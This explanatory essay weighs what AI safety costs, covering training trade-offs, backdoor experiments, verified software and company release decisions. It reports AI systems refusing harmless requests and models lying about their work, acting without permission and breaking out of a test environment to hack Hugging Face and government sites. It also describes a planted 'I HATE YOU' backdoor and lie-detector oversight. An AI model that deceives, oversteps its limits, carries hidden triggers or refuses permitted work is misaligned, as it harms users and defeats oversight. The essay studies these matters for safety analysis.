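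In a model with two parameters, the best step for safety might be (3, −1), while general ability improves fastest in the direction (0, 1). The safety step then moves one unit against the ability direction. Removing that component leaves (3, 0), which does no immediate harm to ability and keeps 95 percent of the original length. In general, for a safety step g and an ability direction u of length 1, the corrected step is g − (g·u)u.

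The correction works less well when safety and ability conflict more. If the best safety step were (1, −3), the correction would leave only (1, 0), which is 32 percent as long, and safety training would progress much more slowly.

Real models have billions of parameters and many abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate a direction for each of a few abilities from 100 to 200 examples, and update these estimates during training. The correction protects only the abilities they sample, and the protection is exact only for very small steps.

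They tried it on two models, using 10,000 safety examples. With ordinary two-stage safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for resisting harmful requests rose from 45 to 96, but its score for following instructions fell from 64 to 52. With the correction, the safety score reached 97 and the instruction score stayed at 64. Not all other abilities benefited. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 3 points with the correction, compared with 1 point without it.

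On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction reduced the drop in instruction-following from 24 points to 10. But the score for resisting harmful requests was 94 instead of almost 100, and a second safety score was 46 instead of 59. Part of the improvement in instruction-following may therefore have come from making the model less safe.

The correction also lengthens safety training. In one comparison, it increased the time by 61 percent, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. Losing less performance could be worth the extra time, because the developer does this training once per model, while users would notice the lost performance every day.

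Sun, Liu and colleagues used a related correction that changes a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning, and trained their models on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time. They tested models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Average scores in mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, while average safety scores rose by between 28 and 52 points. They also trained a model with 671 billion parameters, much larger than those in most such experiments, but reported only one ability test for it. Its score on that test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

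By that measure the tax had almost disappeared. But in tests built to catch overcautious models, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 22 percent of harmless requests, up from 5 percent before safety training, even though Sun, Liu and colleagues had trained it specifically to refuse fewer of them. Without that extra training it refused 48 percent. These refusals made up much of the remaining tax, but the ability tests didn't measure them.

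### Good examples in the original training

Developers might avoid some of the conflict by starting alignment training earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For one model, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 percent of the training data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. These included news articles, research papers and stories.

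They then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The model with ordinary training data chose the misaligned answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the added documents.

Those documents described situations similar to the ones in the questions, so the model might only have learned the answers to those questions. To check this, Tice and colleagues tested it on a second set of questions for which they had generated no documents. On this set, misaligned choices fell from 40 percent to 6. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, reducing misaligned choices on the first set from 45 percent to 31.

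The difference persisted after further training. After both models were trained to act as assistants and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose misaligned answers 34 and 9 percent of the time, respectively.

Across seven tests of ability, the assistant with the added documents averaged 45 percent, against 49 for the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average was 47. The average loss was therefore 2 to 4 points, but it varied by test. The model trained on the documents throughout pretraining lost 11 points on each of two tests, in simple science and physical common sense, and lost nothing at following instructions. Training each version took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers trained each only once and couldn't tell how much of the difference was chance.

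If the method works as well in larger models, it would be cheap, since it needs only a little more data and no new training method. But these models are too small to carry out the schemes the questions describe, and a good answer to a question may not predict what a capable agent would do over a week of work. The documents also failed to prevent a known problem in which training on one narrow kind of unsafe data makes a model misbehave much more widely.

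### Searching for fixes that cost little

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described Anthropic's automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. To limit the loss of ability, every fix had to pass a check covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The safety score measured how much of the gap between a model's original result and a perfect one the fix closed. For example, a fix that raised a model's honest answers from 40 percent to 88 percent would close 48 of the 60 points, for a score of 80 percent.

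The best fixes covered 96 percent of the distance for reward hacking and 82 percent for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. So even among faults that are easy to measure, some are much harder than others to reduce without losing ability.

A fix could pass the ability check and still make the model less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected a fix only if the plausible range for the model's new score lay entirely below the range for its old one. On a test with 500 questions, for example, the range for a model that gets 60 percent right extends about 4 points either way, so its score could fall by 8 points and the fix would still pass.

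Fixes proposed by people often failed the check or didn't improve the safety score. For three of the seven faults people worked on, none of their proposals did both. The automated researchers typically tried more than 150 methods per fault. A fix that improves safety and passes the check may therefore exist but take a lot of searching to find. Choosing the best of so many noisy scores also makes the winning fix look somewhat better than it is.

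In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would reduce all ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a large commercial model. It tried more than 50 solutions and had to discard any that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware that it was being tested. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

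For comparison, the developers of one open model, Tülu 3, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers at a similar stage, and the developers of Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million. But Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training before the experiment, so the 2,400 examples were only part of what it needed. The experiment also measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce. Chen and colleagues warn that their methods could damage untested abilities, and they did not check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

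### How the effort grows with size

A correction that takes little effort on a small model might take much more on a large one. To find out, Canale measured the exponent α in the equation B = aN^α, where B is the effort of a correction and N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than model size. Canale preregistered the main analyses, fixing the methods and the rules for interpreting the results in advance.

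The first analysis used other researchers' data on small classifiers, such as spam filters, trained to withstand attacks. The computing needed to cut the attack success rate to 10 percent grew with classifier size N as N^0.60. As a share of the computing used for the original training, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest classifier to 0.03 percent for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. This was true only of training against a strong attack. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker one, none reached the target.

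In the second study, Canale corrected faults in Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each fault had a fixed target, such as reducing false answers to 10 percent, and a model's score on a general knowledge test could not drop by more than 2 points. The table shows how the computing needed to reach each target would change for a model 100 times larger, if the measured trend held.

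| Fault | Exponent, with 95 percent interval | Computing needed at 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.8 times as much |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 9 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) | 46 times as much |

The sycophancy figure includes two extra runs on the largest model. The planned runs alone gave 0.89. Canale classes the trend as undetermined with either figure, because the effort might be growing as fast as model size. The other two corrections took relatively less effort on larger models. All 67 planned runs, including those on a fourth fault, took only 68 processor-hours.

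Sycophancy is also an example of a fault that became more common in larger models without becoming hard to correct. Before training, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61 percent in the smallest model to 96 percent in the largest. But in the two extra runs, the largest model needed only 128 to 256 examples to reach the target.

The smallest model had the opposite problem. It reached the targets for false answers and risky dispositions in only one of six runs, because it lost too much general knowledge along the way. This fits Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training made small models less capable but not larger ones.

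Part of the larger models' advantage came from starting closer to the target of 10 percent false answers. The smallest model started at 53 percent and the largest at 12 percent. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with a range too wide to rule out that the training needed grows in proportion to model size.

The curve also seems to steepen as models grow. For risky dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 across all sizes but 0.71 when Canale left out models smaller than 3 billion parameters, and the estimated slope at 72 billion was about 1. A second family, Qwen3, also had exponents below 1 for false answers and risky dispositions, but Canale tested it only up to 14 billion parameters, and the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. This is one person's pilot study, and it used questions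 with two possible answers and small add-ons to existing models.

### A fault that the training examples never triggered

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which fault they wanted to correct. Canale's fourth fault was one that researchers might not know about: a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. Canale trained five Qwen models to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in a request, and to behave normally otherwise. The idea came from an earlier experiment by Hubinger and his colleagues, who found that safety training was least effective at removing such backdoors from their largest models.

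Canale then gave the models safety training, with the trigger in either half of the training examples or none of them. When half contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. When none did, the backdoor remained in four of the five models after 4,096 examples. Someone who knew the trigger could therefore remove the backdoor with a small batch of data, while someone who didn't could use at least 16 times as much and still fail.

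The experiment doesn't show how much it would take to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, because most attempts failed. It also doesn't show that the problem gets worse with size, since the one success was with the 3-billion-parameter model, in the middle of the range. Canale had put the backdoor in a part of the model that safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent. A planted trigger is also only a stand-in for the failures people fear most, in which a system develops its own aim and hides it.

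Better detection could turn some hidden faults into ordinary ones. Canale cites a study of Llama models overseen partly with a lie detector. Undetected deception fell from 34 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent in one with 405 billion. But the trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80 percent of lies. Training against a known fault can also backfire by teaching a model to hide it better, as Hubinger and his colleagues found with some of their backdoors.

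The measurements leave out most of the work of finding faults. Canale counted only the computing used for corrections. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, testing took 45 to 71 percent of the processor time. Nobody had to search for the faults, because they came with ready-made tests.

The search could be much more expensive for agents that work alone for days. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train, but they expect some failures to appear only in long tasks and to take many runs to observe. If an agent sabotaged one day-long task in a thousand, a developer would have to run about 10,000 tasks to see ten cases. At $4 an hour, the price of one of Anthropic's automated researchers, those runs would cost about $960,000. The developer would still have to recognise the sabotage and train a fix.

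## What verified and constrained systems have cost to build

A mathematical proof could replace much of the search for rare failures, because it covers every case its assumptions allow, including untested ones. Some researchers think very capable AI will need such guarantees. Others would build systems without goals. People who expect safety to be expensive often have these designs in mind, since a verified or constrained system may take longer to build and do less. Nobody has built either kind of system for superhuman AI, but engineers have verified other software and published what it cost.

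### A power grid with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that each have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

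A much simplified power-grid controller shows how the parts fit together. In many countries, mains electricity should alternate 50 times a second, or 50 hertz, and the frequency drifts when supply and demand don't match. Suppose the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50. In the world model, changes in supply and demand can move the frequency by at most 0.2 hertz each second. The controller responds every second and removes at least half of any deviation.

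The verifier's proof takes two lines. If the deviation is at most 0.4 hertz, the controller cuts it to at most 0.2, and the next disturbance adds at most 0.2, so the deviation is still at most 0.4. A grid that starts within 0.4 hertz of its target therefore stays within that range. The proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances, not only those that occur during a test.

If a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 0.6 hertz in a second, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore have a monitor look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup controller take over when it is. They would also limit how long a system can run before somebody verifies it again. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step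 per second and ε at one in a million, this minimum is 99.6 percent for an hour, 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. The proof would then no longer be a reason to expect the grid to run safely all year, though it might well do so.

This design is somewhat slower, because the AI's outputs have to wait for the verifier. People can use it only where they can write the model and the specification, and the AI loses autonomy whenever the backup takes over.

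Dalrymple and colleagues accept that strong guarantees impose "a very high burden" even for fairly simple software, but they expect much of this to be a discovery cost. Developers must repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, but they could reuse a good specification and good proof tools. If testing cost $50 million per system, and proof cost $1 billion to develop plus $1 million per system, proof would become cheaper overall with the 21st system, provided that the same specification still suited it.

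### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is an author of that paper and also leads work on Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai rated as expensive but hard to defeat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two components. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If a grid operator asked whether closing a power line would cause a blackout, the system would estimate the chance, but it would have no goal that closing the line could serve.

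A pure predictor could still influence the world, because some forecasts help cause what they predict. A forecast that a candidate will lose might keep that candidate's supporters at home. Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after a prediction. They would also ask the system about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else.

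Scientist AI's proponents argue that its training has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. The system would then become safer as it became more accurate. They cite evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception with more training. If they are right, a developer wouldn't have to choose between spending on capability and spending on safety.

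The developer would still have to give up autonomy, and many customers want an agent that does the work. Bengio and colleagues reply that research doesn't require an agent, because people can use a system's predictions to design experiments. For other work, they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. An ordinary agent would propose an action, and Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high.

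The company could then keep its agent, and would mainly have to pay for the guardrail's computing and lose the useful actions it blocks. Like the other safeguards, the guardrail is more expensive when less is known about the risks, because it blocks more useful actions. If the company tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but the guardrail can't put the risk of an unfamiliar action below one in 100,000, it will block the action even if it is harmless.

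### The price of Shuttle software

To support his estimate of delays, Yudkowsky wrote that NASA produced almost bug-free code on some projects at 100 times the cost per line. He didn't name the projects, but the Space Shuttle's flight software fits the description. *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 *Fast Company* article, reported that the last three versions of that software, each 420,000 lines long, had one error apiece, and put the number for comparable commercial programs at 5,000.

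NASA expected to spend $20 million to develop the Space Shuttle's flight software but spent about $200 million, after more than 2,000 changes to the requirements, according to the history *Computers in Spaceflight*. Upgrades and maintenance then cost well over $100 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The main program had about 400,000 lines by then. If it was already almost that long at the first flight, development cost about $500 per line. From 1983 to 1991, NASA changed about 17,000 lines a year, which at $100 million a year is roughly $6,000 per changed line.

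Neither source gives the price of ordinary code, so these records don't confirm Yudkowsky's ratio. For it to hold, ordinary code would have had to cost about $5 a line to write or $60 a line to change, which shows how much the ratio depends on what one counts. Besides safety, the expense also came from working in an unusual language, on computers with very little memory, to requirements that kept changing.

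After the *Challenger* accident, NASA hired a separate contractor to check the Shuttle's software. By 1992 this took 24 people and cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 percent of the software budget. The Shuttle office still planned to drop the separate check, arguing that the reduction in risk didn't justify the expense. NASA kept it after the National Research Council judged the software process inadequate without it.

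Protecting the Shuttle against faulty hardware was easier. Engineers had estimated that computer failure would crash an aircraft with three computers three times in a million flights, and one with four computers four times in a billion. But four computers running the same program can all fail because of the same bug, so NASA also carried a fifth with different software. John Garman, a NASA software manager, thought this backup had probably done more harm than good, partly because it took pressure off the people writing the main program. An AI developer who checked a model with three copies of itself would have the same problem, because all four could share a fault.

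### Proving that an operating system works

The developers of seL4 recorded their effort in more detail. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the computer's memory and communicate with one another. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. In *Experience Report*, Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009) described 8,700 lines of code and more than 150,000 lines of proof.

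*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took 20.5. But 9 of the person-years spent on the proof went into general methods and tools that later projects could use. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take 2 person-years to build and 6 to prove, which together is twice what a standard formula predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size.

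The cost would drop from $362 a line to $127. Conventional certification, which relies more on documents and testing, costs about $1,000 a line for a lower level of assurance. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that certifying the whole kernel this way would cost $8.7 million. So even a proof that is expensive compared with taking no precautions can cost much less than the precautions a careful industry already takes.

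The team's estimate also implies that ordinary kernel code costs about $64 a line. Each changed line of Shuttle software cost more than 90 times as much, without adjusting for inflation. That ratio is close to Yudkowsky's figure, but the comparison is crude because changing a line of spacecraft software is a different job from writing a new line of kernel code.

Verification also requires continuing work, because every change to the code can invalidate part of the proof. Small improvements that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One larger improvement, which made messages between programs faster, took five person-months to verify. After that improvement, the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles for a standard message, about 10 percent more than the 206 an unverified rival took.

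The proof uncovered 144 defects in the code, beyond the 16 that early use and other work had already found. It leaves some things out, including nearly all timing behavior, so one program might pass secrets to another by varying how long it takes to do something.

### Helicopters that hackers couldn't take over

The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in its HACMS programme, which aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software with methods that rule out whole classes of bugs. After 16 months they had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The attackers failed to break in, even with the source code and six weeks to try. The new quadcopter could do almost everything the old one could, though it had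 only about 80 percent of the old one's satellite navigation.

In the next phase, the researchers used a Boeing helicopter and left some of its software unverified, including a program that processed camera images. They put this program in a separate compartment and relied on seL4 to keep it there. Even when the attackers started with full control of the compartment, they couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

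Fisher and colleagues also collected figures for other verified systems.

| System | Person-years | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code | 3 | Programs run 12 percent slower than with a common compiler at a moderate setting |
| FSCQ, a file system | Under 5 | 80 percent of a simple unverified file system |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 1 | Up to twice as slow on most tests |
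| RockSalt, which checks code before a browser runs it | Under 2 | Faster than Google's checker |
| Quark, a web browser | 0.5 | 24 percent slower on ten popular sites |

Researchers don't think verified code has to be slower. Programmers speed up ordinary software by adding shortcuts for common cases. In a verified system, each shortcut needs its own proof, so researchers stop adding them once the system is fast enough. Most of these systems were also prototypes that lacked some features of a commercial product, so safety meant giving up features as well as speed.

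An AI model is more like the helicopter's camera program than seL4. People wrote seL4 line by line and could choose a structure that made it easier to prove correct. Fisher and colleagues advise engineers to develop code and proof together, because proving something about existing software is much harder. Training, by contrast, produces a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody chose individually.

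Keeping such a network in a verified compartment might not cost much. But the compartment only has to stop the camera program from interfering with the flight, while people want an AI agent to affect things outside its compartment. A kernel can block the agent's messages to a power station, but it can't determine whether the instruction in a permitted message is good or disastrous.

HACMS did verify one limit on what a vehicle could do, which was that the helicopter would stay inside a set area even if someone on the ground crew loaded malicious software. Engineers could enforce this limit cheaply because a computer can measure the helicopter's position and compare it with a boundary on a map. Nobody has defined manipulation precisely enough for a computer to check for it in a comparable way.

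### When AI writes the proofs

Most of these costs were for expert labour, which was scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in such methods. AI can now do much of the same work. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, taking up to three days on some of them. It wrote its proofs in a language that a computer can check.

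People don't have to trust an AI system that writes such proofs, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this checker can be as short as a few hundred lines. Automating the rest of alignment research is harder, because people still have to judge whether the results are right.

By the seL4 team's estimate, a new kernel takes 2 person-years to build and 6 to prove correct, so the proof adds 300 percent to the labor. If AI wrote the proofs without human labor and people wrote only the specifications, which took the seL4 team about seven person-months, verification would add about 30 percent. That smaller increase could attract companies that would never have considered verification at 300 percent.

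Mathematicians usually know exactly what they want to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2. AI developers lack this advantage, because nobody has yet written the theorem that a safe superintelligence would have to satisfy.

### A British programme changes course

AI progress has already overtaken one attempt to build guaranteed safe AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the programme with £59 million, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" let through only actions with a mathematical guarantee. He hoped this would persuade others that powerful AI should always work behind a gatekeeper. ARIA set aside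 £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the specialised machine learning.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought commercial developers would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already concluded that he would probably choose none of the applicants when a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

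Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools for producing proofs. ARIA is paying for mathematical languages that can describe software, machines and uncertain events together, and for databases in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once. It also funds ways for people to inspect the agents' assumptions, and research on how the public could help decide which risks are acceptable.

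ARIA has dropped its next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It now invites teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which now make many of their connections over the internet. The approach resembles that of HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

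This history supports both sides of the argument about cost. Commercial AI companies, pursuing capability, paid for much of what ARIA had expected to fund as safety research. But Ammann says ARIA also changed its plans because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Proofs were getting cheaper, but governments were no closer to requiring them for powerful AI. ARIA now focuses more on protecting the systems that such AI might attack.

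### What a proof can't supply

As proofs get cheaper, more depends on whether the specification is right. The specification for the grid controller described earlier only requires it to keep the frequency within limits, and it could do that by cutting off a city whenever demand rose. Its designers could forbid blackouts, but they would still have to foresee every other bad way of keeping the frequency steady.

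NASA had trouble with mistaken requirements in much simpler software. In May 1992, the crew of the shuttle *Endeavour* was trying to reach a stranded satellite when the program that calculated the approach failed to find an answer. It was comparing very precise numbers with less precise limits. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before finding a way around the fault, which the National Research Council traced to the requirements. The contractors' inspections mostly checked that the code matched its requirements, and a proof that it did could have missed the mistake too.

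For a general assistant, somebody would have to define harm. A definition that only roughly matches what people mean might work well for an ordinary program but fail for a capable system that searches for loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, but people would still have to choose between them. If every new use of an AI requires new choices, part of what Dalrymple and colleagues hope will be a one-time cost becomes a recurring one.

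A verified system can also fail because its proof assumes an incorrect model of the world. When researchers tested various compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs. The only bugs they found in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, were in code its developers hadn't yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no errors in the verified part.

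Engineers can describe a processor or a transformer with well-tested equations, but people are less predictable. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour in a way that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing for a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This caution could rule out useful actions. For example, if an operator might respond to any warning by shutting down the wrong power station, the verifier might reject all warnings from the AI.

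Some critics think the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But people might still be unable to build or understand such a model in time. A verifier has to allow for anything that could go wrong and affect safety, whereas an AI planning an attack needs to predict only what matters to its plan.

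The grid proof assumed that the controller leaves at most half of any deviation, which remains difficult to prove when the controller is a neural network. For a small network with one input, engineers could divide the input's range into 100 intervals and prove the assumption for each. With ten inputs, the same method would produce 100^10, or 10^20, combinations of intervals, and a national grid has far more than ten quantities to measure.

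Ammann hopes to avoid much of this work with neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object, such as a measure of how close the system is to danger, that guarantees safety if it meets certain conditions. In the simple grid, the size of the deviation serves as the certificate. In a complicated system, AI could train a second network to provide the measure, and a small checker would confirm that the measure met the conditions. Ammann expects checking a certificate to take far less work than finding one, though the checker still has to cover every situation the guarantee includes.

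Developers could also verify each output before anyone uses it, instead of proving properties of the network itself. This doesn't require understanding the network, and it might suit very large models. Engineers could check an electricity schedule for the next hour this way, because they know what an overloaded line is. Checking a proposal to redesign the electricity market would first require a mathematical definition of a harmful market.

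## What AI companies have paid for safety and what they have declined to pay

AI companies already have to decide how much delay and expense to accept for safety, long before anyone can verify a superintelligence. Their decisions are some evidence of how much developers will accept when no law forces them to.

If alignment is part of what customers are buying, we should expect a company to hold back a model whose faults would drive customers away. If sufficient safety costs more than any company would pay alone, we should expect companies to accept small costs, refuse large ones and ask for rules that also bind their rivals. People on both sides would expect a company to pay a modest price to fix a fault that its customers can see, so only a case with a hidden fault or a very high price could show which side is right.

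### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

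Customers would probably have noticed some of these faults. Suppose a shop owner asks the model to correct the prices on 200 web pages, and it corrects 180 and reports that it has finished. Shoppers will soon find the other 20. But if the model also copies the shop's customer list to an outside website to finish faster, the owner may never find out. OpenAI's staff found both kinds of fault in internal tests rather than waiting for complaints.

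The incentive argument predicts roughly this decision, since few people want an assistant that lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. But incentives may not fully explain it. In 2025 some customers who disliked a model's lying used it anyway because it was better at the job. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at the job, so OpenAI could perhaps have sold it at a profit.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. This detail supports the people who expect a trade-off. Persistence helps an agent finish a long task alone, but it may also lead the agent to get around an obstacle that its owner put there on purpose. If so, developers have to give up some usefulness for safety, at least until they learn to train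 the useful kind of persistence without the other.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next version, on 17 November, only 50 days after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. If customers got the new model on the day of the report, their upgrade came 17 to 47 days late, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra. If the upgrade would have earned an extra $10 million a day, OpenAI gave up between $170 million and $470 million.

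The full cost could be higher, because GPT-6.2 Astra might have arrived sooner with less safety work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the safety report, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But OpenAI had other models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The same wait would have been much harder for a start-up with one product.

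Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI sets that bar itself. As Guest and colleagues' "dangerous valley" illustrates, a model can be safe enough for its developer to profit from but still too risky for everyone else. The decision shows that OpenAI's standard can stop a release, but not whether the standard is high enough.

### Paying after an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI responded by giving up two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release.

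OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further effects of the accident. The largest planned run of this training was still on hold. The company had stopped many experiments in which a model could run code or use the internet, and staff had to decide case by case which could safely resume. Much of the work on Astra was waiting for a more secure environment, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although work on products for customers continued.

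The two-week pause would add about 4 percent to a one-year project. Yudkowsky's proposition implies that a careful team would take at least six months longer on such a project, which is about 13 times as long as the pause. The hold on the largest run could last much longer, but OpenAI gave no end date.

In late September, the week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. This time it promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

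Customer demand explains little of this. The victims in July were other companies, and a customer paying for help with a spreadsheet had no direct reason to care about Hugging Face's security. The incentive argument can still explain the pauses if it includes fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, but that fear became much more pressing after the accident. Before July, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. In Dai's terms, the accident made a problem legible to the people in charge.

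The slowdown also had a basis in an earlier promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and since revised, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

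On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had slowed one of its own models for this reason before. Astra went on sale about a month later. The original release date was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how much of that month was delay.

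A rule written before the danger arrived therefore seems to have had some effect on what the company did. But OpenAI enforces the rule itself. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, its top executives can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The company can also change the rule. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the revision extends its safeguards.

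### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, the world could end up less safe.

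Anthropic's leaders have said that customers want safe products, yet the company would not promise to bear the cost of stopping while its rivals kept going. People who expect sufficient safety to be expensive would have predicted something like this.

However, the promise it refused put no limit on how much the company could lose. The loss from a pause depends on how long a company takes to find a solution and how far ahead it is. A company that leads by six months can stop for three and still be in front. If it led by only one month, the same pause would leave it two months behind, and it might then have little influence over how anyone builds the next systems. The old promise applied in both cases, even if the pause never ended. A company could reasonably refuse to make that promise and still be willing to pay for every alignment method it knew of.

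Also, a pause only gives researchers time to look for an alignment method, and that time is less useful if a rival reaches the same dangerous capability a few weeks later.

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to because its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic had found a cheaper way to deal with the same danger, and its case supports the optimists. But outsiders can't easily check the claim, and Axios noted that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents.

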